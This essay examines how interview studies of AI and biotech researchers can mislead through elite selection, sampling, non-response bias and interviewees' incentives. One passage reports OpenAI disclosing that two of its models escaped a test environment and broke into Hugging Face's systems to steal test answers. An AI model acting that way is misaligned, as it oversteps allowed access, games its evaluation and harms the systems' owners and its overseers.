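# How interview studies of leading AI and biotech researchers can mislead

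## What is an elite interview, and what is it used to find out about researchers?

An elite interview is a research interview with someone chosen for their influence, high rank or rare knowledge. Political scientists use the method with legislators and officials, management researchers with company executives, and sociologists of science with eminent scientists. In the past few years, several small teams have used it to ask people who build artificial intelligence (AI) models what they expect from the technology and what worries them. Similar work on biochemists and geneticists began decades earlier. Most of these studies are small, and the AI ones have had between five and about a hundred interviewees. Outsiders have few other ways to learn how such researchers think or why their employers act as they do. How far a study can be trusted depends mainly on what a reader wants to learn from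 it.

### Who counts as elite

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of elites. *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants* (Solarino and Aguinis, 2020) lists fifteen, the oldest of which covers only top-ranking business executives. Richards (1996), whose definition political scientists use, defined elites as people who hold, or have held, a privileged position in society and are therefore likely to have had more influence on political outcomes than the general public. Including people who used to hold such positions is useful in the study of AI, because former employees of a company may speak more freely than current ones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, including four who used to work at frontier labs, the companies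 that develop the most capable AI models.

The part of the definition about political outcomes fits researchers less well. An engineer may know exactly why a model failed its tests but have no influence on a legislature. Hochschild (2009), in *Conducting Intensive Interviews and Elite Interviews*, leaves social standing out of the definition and counts an interviewee as elite if the interviewer chose that person by name or position, for a particular reason, and not at random.

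Glas (2021), in *Positionality, Power, and Positions of Power*, objects to treating "elite" as a fixed category. After more than 100 interviews with people who would normally be called elite, Glas found them much less uniform than the methods literature assumes. Harvey (2011), in *Strategies for Conducting Elite Interviews*, adds that job titles can misrepresent what people do, and that people gain and lose elite status over time and from one place to another. In one of Harvey's examples, from biotechnology, the researcher Parry found that informal, scattered networks of people, largely invisible from outside, held critical knowledge in the international trade in genetic material, and that this knowledge was not necessarily in the traditional institutions.

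The same is true in AI research. A doctoral student who spends a year inside a frontier lab may know things about its unreleased systems that no professor elsewhere knows, but may not know why the board approved a merger. So whether someone is elite depends on the question. Field and colleagues describe all their interviewees as leading researchers, and their list includes three professors and five doctoral students. That is reasonable if the students have the relevant knowledge, but a reader who pictures 25 heads of laboratories is mistaken. Nobel laureates are a much clearer case. *Interviewing an Ultra-Elite* (Zuckerman, 1972) coined the term "ultra-elite" for them and the few others with the most influence, prestige and power in their sphere.

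### The semi-structured format

In *Elite Interviewing Module*, Evans sorts interviews by how tightly the interviewer controls the questions. In a structured interview, everybody hears the same questions in the same words and order, much as in an opinion poll. An unstructured interview opens with a general question and then follows the conversation. In between is the semi-structured interview, where the interviewer has a list of topics or questions but varies the wording, order and follow-up questions from one person to the next. Evans thinks political scientists probably use this type most. Field and colleagues also used semi-structured interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and had three blocks of questions, on whether AI would automate AI research, on how organisations would and should respond, and on risks and governance.

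The case for loosening the interviewer's control goes back to the political scientist Lewis Dexter, whose book *Elite and Specialized Interviewing* appeared in 1970. Dexter defined the elite interview almost entirely by how it is conducted, rather than by who is interviewed. In a review of the book, Littig (2008) quotes him as defining it as an interview with any interviewee who receives "special, nonstandardized treatment". The interviewer stresses the interviewee's own definition of the situation, encourages them to structure the account, and lets them decide to a considerable extent what is relevant. Littig remarks that this now describes nearly every qualitative interview. Dexter also advised that the best way to interview depends on the situation, including the interviewer's skills and personality.

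The political scientists Aberbach and Rockman wrote in 2002 that the choice of interview format depends on the purpose of the study. Open questions suit subjects on which little research exists, and studies of how people organise their own thoughts. Aberbach and Rockman also observe, in a passage that Harvey quotes, that elites dislike being confined to closed questions and prefer to explain "why they think what they think".

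Answers to open questions are hard to compare. If one researcher brings up the theft of model files as a danger and another does not, nobody can tell whether the second disagrees or just didn't get to it. To get around this, Harvey's study of skilled British expatriates in Vancouver asked an open question first (what would make you stay in Canada or go back?) and then asked for a rating from 0 to 10 on each of five possible reasons for returning. The open answer shows what comes to mind unprompted, and the ratings let the interviewer compare people.

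### Three uses of the same sentence

Interviewers put these conversations to three uses: reconstructing what happened, estimating what a group believes, and learning how its members reason and talk. The same words can serve all three, and they need different support each time. Suppose that a scientist at a frontier lab says this (the sentence is invented):

"We held the model back for two months because everyone on the team was worried about misuse."

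For a historian of the company, the sentence is testimony about an event. It contains at least three claims: that the company delayed the release, that the delay lasted two months, and that worry about misuse caused it. Dated emails or release records could settle the first two. The cause is harder to establish, since a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product would have produced the same delay. For that, the historian needs accounts from other people who took part in the decision, preferably some with different interests, and documents from before anyone knew how the release would turn out. Who gave the interviews matters much more than how many there are because, as Solarino and Aguinis put it, the answers of elite informants carry unequal weight, since only a few have access to privileged information.

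The sentence is of little use for estimating how common worry about misuse is among AI researchers, because it gives only one person's view and hearsay about the rest of a team. An estimate needs a defined population, a sample in which every member has a known chance of selection, the same question for everybody, and answers from most of those selected. Even then, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a researcher draws 25 people at random from a large population and half of them say they are worried, the usual 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. With 97 people it is still about 10. Evans notes that congressional scholars who want to generalise often conduct 50 or more interviews. Hochschild, writing about long interviews with ordinary citizens, calls it a mistake to treat interviewees as a very small survey sample. One warning sign, for Hochschild, is any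 sentence that tries to show that more of one type of interviewee than of another gave a certain answer. The warning applies at least as strongly to people whom a researcher has picked by name.

The sentence is useful to someone studying how researchers reason, even if it is false. The speaker treats worry as a sufficient reason, attributes it to the whole team, and says "we" where a manager may have decided alone. Studying this requires the exact wording, the question that came before it, and examples of how the same people explain delays elsewhere, for instance in a scientific paper or to investors. An evasive or self-flattering answer would spoil an attempt to reconstruct what happened, but here it is part of what is being studied. It still doesn't show how many researchers talk this way.

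Hochschild makes much the same distinction, between interviews meant to establish what a particular person did and remembers, and interviews meant to show how people connect their ideas. For Hochschild, elite interviews are mainly the first kind, and interviews with ordinary people are the second. People who study AI researchers tend to choose interviewees for their position, as in an elite interview, but then ask mostly about beliefs and expectations, as in the second kind.

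### The main studies

Much of the experience with interviewing researchers comes from three bodies of work on natural scientists. Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates for *Scientific Elite*, a book on how merit and privilege combine in a scientific career. In *Opening Pandora's Box*, Gilbert and Mulkay (1984) studied biochemists who worked on oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells make most of their ATP, a molecule that carries energy. They compared what the scientists said in semi-structured interviews with how they wrote in research papers, and looked for interpretative repertoires, or recurring ways of describing actions and beliefs. Later, sociologists at Cardiff University interviewed geneticists about the search for a disease gene.

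The AI studies are recent. Vael Gates interviewed machine-learning researchers in 2022, and FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, published interviews with safety specialists in 2024. Two smaller projects, one by David Owen and one by Jared Leibowich and colleagues, studied the automation of AI research. Field and colleagues studied the same subject in 2025 but focused on risks and governance, which they thought the two earlier projects had mostly left out.

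| Study | Published | Interviewees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman | 1977 | 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States | Trace careers and the growth of advantage in science |
| Gilbert and Mulkay | 1984 | 34 biochemists | Compare how scientists account for their work in talk and in print |
| Cardiff group | 1990s | Geneticists who had searched for a disease gene | Examine how scientists tell the story of a discovery |
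| Gates | 2023 | 97 machine-learning researchers | Learn how researchers see the future of AI and respond to arguments about its risks |
| Owen | 2024 | 8 AI researchers | Describe the tasks in AI research and when AI might do them |
| Leibowich and colleagues | 2024 | 5 AI researchers | Find the bottlenecks if AI did all AI research |
| FAR AI | 2024 | 17 AI safety specialists | Collect views on how advanced AI could go wrong and what to do |
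| Field and colleagues | 2026 | 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits | Record views on automated AI research, its risks and its governance |

The five AI studies mainly aim to estimate what researchers expect and to understand their reasoning, rather than to reconstruct a particular event. Their design is better suited to understanding reasoning, because five people can explain an argument about bottlenecks in full detail but cannot show how many of their colleagues accept it.

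### How interviewers find their interviewees

Most elite studies rely on purposive sampling, in which the researcher chooses interviewees for what they can contribute. This is usually the right method for reconstructing events, as Tansey (2007) argues in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*. Process tracing means following, step by step, how a cause led to an outcome, and it depends on reaching the people who took part in those steps. Random sampling is a poor way to find them. If three people in a company of 1,000 made a decision, a random sample of 25 employees will miss all three about 93% of the time. In *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo therefore advise researchers to fit both the sample and the questions to the explanation they want to test.

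Snowball sampling means asking interviewees to recommend further interviewees. It helps when an outsider cannot tell who knows what. Cairney, Williams and Head (2026), in *Interviewing policymaker elites*, recommend it for relatively closed settings that run on informal networks, such as a frontier lab. But interviewees recommend people they know, who tend to work on similar problems and often share their outlook, so a sample that starts with researchers who worry about AI may never reach anyone outside their circle.

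Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion" (the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace) and eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through professional contacts from a training programme for AI safety research. To offset the bias of recruiting through acquaintances, the team asked early interviewees to name people who might see things differently or disagree with them. This widens the range of arguments collected, which a study of reasoning needs, but it does not make the sample representative. A researcher who thought the idea too silly to write about, attended none of the workshops and had no friends in the network had little chance of being invited, and an estimate of opinion in the field would need to establish how many such researchers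 exist. Those who decline an invitation can skew the sample further.

### How researchers differ from politicians

Much of the advice on elite interviewing comes from work with politicians and civil servants, and some of it works poorly for interviews with researchers. One problem is that the interviewer may not understand the answers. In *Elite specialized interviewing*, Rich, Brians and colleagues recommend specialised interviewing for cases where researcher and respondent may not share a vocabulary. A political scientist can usually follow a senator's account of a vote, but would find it much harder to probe a claim that a new training method will stop working at larger scale. An interviewer who cannot probe such a claim can only record it. Even an interviewer with the same expertise as the respondent can have this difficulty, because terms in AI are often unsettled. Field and colleagues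 gave participants a definition of each key term when it first came up.

According to Solarino and Aguinis, politicians are used to dealing with the public, while business elites answer questions with more suspicion because they fear losing an advantage to a competitor or having their words used against them. The contrast is weaker for civil servants because, as Cairney and colleagues point out, confidential advice to ministers limits what officials can discuss. But governments hold inquiries and publish transcripts, and some of what officials know reaches the public record years later. A private company has no general duty to open its files, so an account of what happened inside a frontier lab or a biotech firm may be impossible to check for a long time, unless a lawsuit or a leak makes the documents public.

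Employees of AI and biotech companies commonly hold shares or options in the firm, so when they predict how soon a model or a drug will succeed, they are also talking about what their own holdings are worth. Politicians have interests too, but voters and journalists know roughly what those are, whereas studies hardly ever report an anonymous interviewee's shareholdings.

Finally, the population is small enough for people to recognise one another. Field and colleagues counted only five companies as frontier labs, and within any of them only a few people may work on a given problem, so a distinctive opinion or turn of phrase can identify a speaker to colleagues. The team therefore replaced names with pseudonyms, generalised the affiliations and let participants review their quotations before publication. All eleven current and former frontier-lab employees are listed as "Research Scientist".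 This protects them, but it also means readers can't tell which of them ran a large team, had just arrived, or had first-hand knowledge of the matter under discussion.

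## Who agrees to be interviewed, and how far can refusals distort the result?

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about AI that automates AI research, and 25 accepted. Of those 25, 20 named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That 80% may not represent the opinion of leading AI researchers in general, because people have to pass several filters to enter an interview sample. The interviewer has to think of them, find a way to reach them and get them to agree, and sometimes an employer has to allow it. Those who agree then suggest others. Each filter can change the result if people who hold a view pass it more easily than people who don't.

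The effect is easiest to follow in odds. If 20 people hold a view and 5 don't, the odds are 4 to 1. If people with the view are twice as likely as others to pass a filter, that filter doubles the odds. Three such filters multiply the odds by eight, so a group in which a third hold the view (odds of 1 to 2) would produce a sample in which 80% do (4 to 1).

### Who is on the list

No register of AI researchers exists, so the team built its own list. They searched Google Scholar for four phrases, including "AI R&D Automation" and "recursive self-improvement" (an AI system improving itself, then using the improved version to improve further). From the results they picked authors who had built new tools for AI-assisted research, or who had argued for or against an intelligence explosion. They also approached people from conference workshops on foundation models that improve themselves without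 human supervision, AI that writes code, AI agents for science, and models that go on learning after training. These two routes supplied 15 of the 25 interviewees.

Recruiting by topic is a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but it also selects people who take it seriously. To rank automated AI research among the most urgent risks, a person must first think it could happen fairly soon, and someone who submits a paper to a workshop on self-improving models probably does. That person may not think it dangerous, since people who build a technology sometimes worry about it less than outsiders do. Recruiting by topic therefore probably inflates belief that automated AI research is possible more than it inflates fear of it. Still, a specialist in medical imaging who has never thought about the risk would be unlikely to rank it high, and had almost no chance of being recruited. One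 of the doctoral students in the sample doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and if that is right, the search left out most of the field.

The team did look for critics, which protects the study against a one-sided set of arguments but does less to balance the finding that 20 of the 25 interviewees (80%) ranked the risk high. Sixteen of the 25 expressed scepticism about explosive growth at some point in their interviews, so at least 11 people were sceptical and still ranked the risk high. Someone who has published a critique of the intelligence explosion may doubt that it will happen and still count automated research as a leading danger. Recruiting more such critics would not bring in the researchers who think the whole subject is minor.

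Other interviewers have started from different lists. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews that FAR AI published in 2024, states that everyone invited already accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Those interviews can show how safety specialists disagree about how a catastrophe might happen, but not how many AI researchers expect one. Gates took most interviewees from researchers with papers at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. A list like that misses engineers who never publish, but it doesn't select people for an interest in risk.

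### Who can be reached, and who needs permission

When Solarino and Aguinis questioned 37 researchers who had published management studies based on elite interviews, 78% named access as one of their main difficulties. The next most common difficulty, named by 41%, was capturing the interviewee's attention. One researcher in their review needed nearly two years of phone calls, networking and meetings with assistants to interview two executives at one manufacturer.

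Researchers who do get interviews often get them through people they know. In one case, an author had been to college with a chief executive's son. Solarino and Aguinis call interviewees found this way "one's own kind of people", a phrase from Dexter, and warn that they tend to share the researcher's assumptions. They advise interviewing outsiders first, while the researcher can still change the questions.

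An employer or assistant who controls access can also decide who speaks. A helpful gatekeeper may skew a sample as much as an obstructive one. After Harvey satisfied one gatekeeper, the gatekeeper contacted about 60 people on his behalf, presumably all people the gatekeeper knew and thought suitable. At a frontier lab, a confidentiality agreement may keep an employee from taking part at all.

The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that fear of ridicule or lost funding, and not just pressure from employers, may keep worried researchers quiet. Lab employees said that their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive improvement. One of them thought that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If they are right, worried academics may have turned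 down the invitation more often than unworried ones, and the sample would understate worry in universities. The team's promise of anonymity should have reduced this effect.

### Who says yes

Gates emailed researchers as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow studying what productive, active AI researchers think about AI and the future of the field. The email offered payment and gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI. It did not mention AI safety, so recipients tired of that debate had no particular reason to delete it. Even so, Gates recalled "off the top of my head" that the response rate in the conference sample was usually below 5%. At 5%, recruiting the 92 interviewees from the conference lists would have taken about 1,840 invitations.

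Gates thought this biased the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, to help, or to earn some money. If sociable researchers have the same opinions about AI as unsociable ones, favouring them doesn't distort an estimate of opinion, even at a response rate of 5%. Favouring people with spare time is more worrying, because researchers rushing to finish a frontier model have little of it and may well see the technology differently.

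Payment probably helped, since it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Gates paid more for a separate group of 11 interviews. Five of these were with individually chosen researchers, most of them senior, and Gates doubted that those five would have agreed without the money. This fits an observation in Solarino and Aguinis that interviewers can buy professionals' time at a suitable rate but cannot buy the time of business leaders.

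Most people invited to take part in large surveys also don't respond. Only 15% answered the 2023 survey of AI researchers described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about the same as the 14% who accepted the invitation from Field and colleagues. The two projects differ in how the organisers drew up the list of people to invite and in what they did about people who didn't take part. The organisers of the 2023 survey took steps against non-response bias.

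Zuckerman had a far easier task in one respect, because Nobel laureates are few and their names are public. She interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States (73%). In *The Sociology of Science and the Garfield Effect*, Zuckerman (2018) recalled the share as four-fifths, which is a little high unless she was using a different total. Her project began as a test of the popular belief that great men working alone make the major discoveries. She asked how collaborations started and ended, how scientists decided authorship, and when they fell out over credit.

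One of the refusals survives. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had shared the 1958 prize in medicine, replied two days after the date on her request. Lederberg (1963) wrote that he could not encourage an interview as a "constructive technique of collecting scientifically useful information". He did not object to her subject. He enclosed material that he thought might suggest a better method, and recommended that she talk to Eugene Garfield, who was developing an index of scientific citations.

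Lederberg did eventually talk to Zuckerman. In an oral history recorded in 2000 and held by the Science History Institute, he confirmed that he had declined, and said that some years later he became close friends with her and her colleague Robert Merton. Her book quotes him on why he started writing a newspaper column. He guessed that he had told her this in 1974, when he saw a great deal of her at Stanford. The three also recorded a conversation while they were working together at a research centre, and a library now holds it as *Transcript of oral history*. He therefore became a source about a decade late, and by then he was a friend of the interviewer, which creates other problems.

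When Lederberg declined to be interviewed, Zuckerman lost useful material. In a later letter to her, Lederberg (1977) discussed whether his former student Norton Zinder might have felt entitled to a share of the 1958 prize, and described the line between winners and others as arbitrary. She had asked the other laureates just this sort of question about credit. Nothing suggests that he declined in order to avoid it. He may have declined partly because he disliked being summarised. In 2000 he said that he turned down nearly all television and radio requests because he would have no control over the result, and that he tended to complicate questions where others simplified them. If many scientists feel that way, interview samples contain too few people with complicated views, and nobody could tell this from the transcripts.

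### Whom the interviewees recommend

Field and colleagues asked interviewees to name people who might disagree, but also asked for researchers who had thought deeply about the topics. The second request works against the first because it leaves out people who dismissed the idea after little thought, and there may be many of them.

Even if all ten people who came through contacts and recommendations ranked automated research among the most severe risks, ten of the other 15 (67%) did so too. Friendship with the authors or with earlier interviewees therefore cannot explain the headline finding by itself. But the team found those 15 by searching for the topic.

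### What the missing 157 could change

Of the 182 people invited, 157 did not take part. Presumably some declined and others never answered or never saw the email. Without any assumptions about their opinions, the share of all invitees who hold the view could be anywhere from 11% to 97%. The low figure (20 out of 182) applies if none of the 157 hold it, and the high figure (177 out of 182) applies if all of them do. The gap of 86 percentage points equals the proportion of invitees who did not take part.

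Both extremes require very odd behaviour. For the share to be 11%, every single person with the view must have accepted the invitation, while only 3% of the others did. A more useful approach is to ask how much likelier people with the view would have to be to accept before the conclusion changed. Call that ratio *k*, and let *s* be the share in the sample, here 0.8. The share among those invited is then

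*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

| How many times as likely people with the view are to accept (*k*) | Share of the 182 who hold it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 33% |

With a ratio of three, 104 of the 182 hold the view and 20 of them (19%) accept, as do five (6%) of the 78 who don't hold it. Neither rate would be surprising for invitations of this kind. The majority disappears at a ratio of four, when the acceptance rates are 22% and 5.5%. That difference is large but not implausible for an hour's unpaid conversation about a subject that some people find gripping and others find silly. The ratio could also be below one, if critics were keener to have their say or if worried academics kept quiet, and then the true share would be above 80%.

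Nobody has measured the ratio. If it lies between one half and four, which seems a fair guess, then between half and nine-tenths of the 182 ranked the risk high. Chance adds further uncertainty, since even a random sample of 25 with this result would be compatible with a share of about 61% to 91% in a large population. These estimates apply to the people invited, who had already been selected by topic, and not to researchers who were never on the list.

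A high response rate greatly limits how far refusals can distort the result. Suppose that 33 of the 41 laureates whom Zuckerman interviewed, again 80%, had given the same answer to some question. Whatever the 15 she did not interview would have said, the share among all 56 would be between 59% and 86%, which is certain to be a majority. At the response rate that Gates recalled, the same calculation gives a range at least 95 points wide, so any conclusion about proportions depends on assuming that people who replied resemble people who didn't.

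Interviewers could narrow the gap with little effort by emailing a single question to everyone who doesn't take part. If 80 of the 157 had answered it, and 40 of those had ranked the risk high, the limits would have moved from 11% and 97% to 33% and 75%. Interviewers could also easily publish the number of invitations and acceptances for each kind of employer and each route of recruitment. Field and colleagues give the 182 only as a total, so readers can't tell whether lab employees accepted more readily than professors.

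### Who becomes a lab researcher

Even if every employee of every frontier lab had agreed to an interview, the sample would still be self-selected, because people choose where to work. Lab employees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay based on the same interviews, Field (2026) adds that the companies attract such people with the chance to influence the technology, very high salaries, and large research budgets.

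If many lab employees already expected rapid AI progress before they were hired, their agreement with one another is much weaker evidence that they are right. Readers may suppose that employees expect rapid progress because they have seen unreleased models. Hiring people who already held this belief doesn't bias a study that aims only to find out what lab employees think, since those people do work there.

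The interviewees also offered the opposite explanation, that experience inside the labs changes people's minds. One said that employees had watched the systems improve year after year while the arguments for an imminent slowdown turned out to be false. Both explanations may well be true, and we can't tell from the interviews how much each contributes. Asking people when they formed their opinion would help a little, but such memories are unreliable. Something they wrote before they joined would be better evidence.

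Universities select people too. A professor in the sample described scepticism as part of academic culture, where a person who doesn't criticise appears not to know enough. Academics' doubts are therefore no more neutral a baseline than the labs' confidence. Former lab employees have worked inside a lab and are no longer employed by it. Their views were mixed on whether the path to automated research is clear, while current employees mostly thought it was. But there were only four former employees, and people who leave a lab may differ from those who stay in the very beliefs being studied.

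### When an unrepresentative sample is good enough

Researchers who do this kind of work have a good reply to most of these complaints, which is that they wanted to collect opinions and the reasons for them, not measure how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues say that they make no definitive claims about a consensus, and that they wanted to explain why participants expected particular outcomes.

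The interviews in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) would be useful even if the eight people who took part were quite untypical. Surveys had already established that researchers disagree enormously about when AI will automate their work, with individual predictions ranging from years to centuries, and Owen used interviews to find out why. Two participants expected AI agents to write code and carry out experiments from plain descriptions within five years. Two others expected modest help from better coding assistants, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Yet all eight thought that automation over those five years would be concentrated in tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. Much of the disagreement was over how soon capable agents would arrive and how much partial automation would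 help in the meantime. A questionnaire limited to dates would not have revealed this.

This defence supports the claim that a competent person in a certain position makes a certain argument, and that the argument runs in a certain way. One interview can be enough to establish that. The defence doesn't support the claim that the study has found all the important arguments, because the filters still apply. If one researcher in ten holds some view, a random sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one person who holds it. If those researchers are only a quarter as likely as others to get through the filters, the chance falls to about 50%.

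For *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviewer sought a range of opinions, backgrounds and levels of seniority, but also chose people who were easy to track down. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential safety organisation, was available, and nobody with similar views took part. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, so the results include their criticisms without a reply. In a study meant to show the range of opinion, missing a view is a more serious fault than including too many people of one type.

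Counts from such studies can mislead even as descriptions of the sample. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted the idea of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two explicitly rejected it, but the other ten did not necessarily all disagree with it. According to the write-up, each count gives only the minimum number who held a view and thought it worth mentioning.

The defence also does not cover comparisons between groups, although these often look qualitative. The first key finding that Field and colleagues list is a divide between frontier labs, where researchers take recursive improvement seriously, and universities, where they are more sceptical. This claim compares two proportions, and it rests on seven current lab employees and nine academics. If most of the academics came from the literature search, which deliberately included critics, and most of the lab employees came through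 contacts in AI safety, a gap would appear even if opinion in the two places were identical. The divide is plausible, and interviewees on both sides described it even though they could not see the whole sample, but its size is unknown.

Authors also tend to claim more when they write for a wider public. Field opens the essay by saying that researchers at top AI companies are "worried about automating one job above all others: their own". The interview evidence for that claim about thousands of people comes from, at most, seven current employees and four former ones. Field later writes that the interviewees agreed recursive improvement is possible and differed only over matters such as its timing and speed, but the original paper records two who clearly dismissed the possibility. Choosing a sample for range is supposed to keep dissenting views like theirs in the results.

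The essay also mentions that, after the interviews, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The signatures show that the expectation extends beyond a few of Field's interviewees. But the signatories chose themselves, and someone can expect automated research soon without ranking it among the worst risks. To estimate how common the view is among employees, one would need to know how many saw the statement and why the others did not sign.

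## Do prominent researchers say in interviews what they think?

Even a perfectly representative sample of researchers would mislead if its members weren't candid. Interviewers worry about this. Of the 37 management researchers Solarino and Aguinis questioned, 30% named getting honest responses as one of their main difficulties. Outright lying is probably the smaller part of the problem, because interviewees can mislead just by choosing which true things to mention. Sincere people can also be wrong, whether about an old discovery they have described many times or about how much an AI tool speeds up their work, but that is a separate problem.

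The sociologist Erving Goffman described impression management in 1956. The term covers anything people say or leave out, deliberately or without noticing, to control how others see them or their organisation. Goffman compared it to acting. In company, people present a version of themselves that suits the occasion, and they relax only "backstage", among those they don't need to impress. An interviewee performs for the interviewer and for eventual readers, who may include colleagues, employers, investors and regulators.

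Jeffrey Berry, a political scientist who studies lobbying, points out in *Validity and Reliability Issues in Elite Interviewing* (2002) that interviewees have no duty to be objective or to tell the truth. Interviewers have a purpose in asking for the meeting, and they easily forget that the interviewee had one in agreeing to it. An AI researcher might want to alert the government, defend an employer, attract recruits or win an argument with a colleague.

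### What experienced interviewers do about it

*Challenges and practices of interviewing business elites* (Ma, Seidl and McNulty, 2021) describes four difficulties in interviewing chief executives, top managers and board members. They are short of time. They know management theory, so they may give textbook answers instead of describing what happened. They are used to dominating a conversation. They also have reputations to protect and long practice at protecting them, often in front of journalists.

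AI lab researchers can give textbook answers too. They have read the well-known essays on AI risk and their own company's safety policy, and can recite the arguments fluently. An interviewer can't easily tell whether they believe those arguments or act on them at work.

To counter this, Ma and colleagues recommend studying public records beforehand and asking about particular decisions. They limit domination by bringing a list of questions, announcing it at the start, and steering back to it when a digression stops being useful. They discourage impression management by promising confidentiality, offering to turn off the recorder, and interviewing several people at the same firm, so that each knows others are giving detailed accounts too. In one study, Ma and Seidl also interviewed each new chief executive six to ten times over two years. Researchers who return like this can save the most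 sensitive questions until they have earned some trust.

Interviewees sometimes become very frank. One chief executive, asked about changes to the firm, said that a new boss has to introduce changes, at least symbolically, to be taken seriously. Three other interviewees compared their interviews to therapy. But the advice on encouraging such frankness comes from experience and earlier literature, not from an experiment that compared answers given with and without these techniques. Someone who enjoys talking may also still tell a flattering story. Interviewing several people about the same decision is more convincing because their accounts can contradict one another. The recent interview studies of AI researchers mostly lack this check, since they ask people at different organisations for opinions about the future.

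### Money, contracts and the right to edit

Lab employees have friends at work and usually own shares in the company, and those shares became far more important in 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing an offering at more than $1 trillion. In 2025, a startup founder had already told Field and colleagues that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and that this depends on managing investors' expectations. Large companies also commonly train senior staff to deal with the media, and a trained speaker can return to a prepared message whatever the question.

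Contracts can silence people without an interviewer knowing. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

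The next month, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about such restrictions. As AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, summarises it, they asked for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns internally
- a culture in which staff can take criticism to regulators and the public
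- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Interviews that former OpenAI staff gave before May 2024 therefore deserve some suspicion where they praise the company or avoid discussing it. Interviewers should ask every former employee whether an agreement limits their answers, although some agreements also forbid revealing that they exist. Ordinary confidentiality terms, which protect technical secrets, remain common. In biotech, an inventor who publicly describes an unpatented method can lose the right to patent it in much of the world. An employee of a listed company who knows unpublished trial results is generally not allowed to share them.

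Interviewers often let prominent researchers edit what they said. Field and colleagues offered participants a review of their quotations and 48 hours to withdraw or change their answers. This probably made participants more candid, since they knew they could take a remark back, but it also let them remove the most revealing remarks afterwards. Authors could help readers judge the effect by reporting how many quotations interviewees changed or withdrew.

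### Why the direction of the bias is hard to predict

These pressures are hard for readers to correct for because they don't all push the same way. A lab researcher has reason to play up a model's abilities to an investor and to play down its dangers to a regulator. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at the same time.

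Social pressure is just as inconsistent. Talk of an intelligence explosion may embarrass an academic but is welcome in the labs. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed for a podcast in June 2026, described "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. People there instead admire startups with slogans such as "Cheat on everything". Around them, a worried researcher may keep quiet, and an unworried one may act more reckless than they are.

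In off-the-record interviews, Sun asked frontier-lab researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all said they had no idea, and most expected few jobs to be left for such a person. A few influential people in the field told her in casual conversation that they didn't care whether humans or AIs ran the world, or even preferred the AIs. Sun does not think this view is common in the labs. Anyone who holds it seems very unlikely to say so in an interview approved by a press office.

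It is easier to guess how drug companies might skew what they say about risk than how AI companies might. Toxicity counts against a drug, so its makers gain nothing by exaggerating it. In AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous often also makes it valuable. A model that can break into computer networks, for example, can help their owners find and fix the flaws. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would soon release its Astra model, it said that the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first. Customers could read this as a safety notice or as a boast about the model's abilities.

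A confession can work the same way. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The break-in was an embarrassing failure of control, but it also demonstrated skill. OpenAI could not easily have kept it quiet, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the authorities.

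### Are warnings a form of promotion?

People who read warnings as promotion can cite the labs' financial motives. The labs answer to investors, and saying that a technology could end the world implies that it is the most powerful product ever made. Warnings may also lead to rules that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers can't. The companies also keep building the technology they warn about. In September, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning about the pace of progress, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Sun's editors almost always ask her whether claims about AI's capabilities are just marketing.

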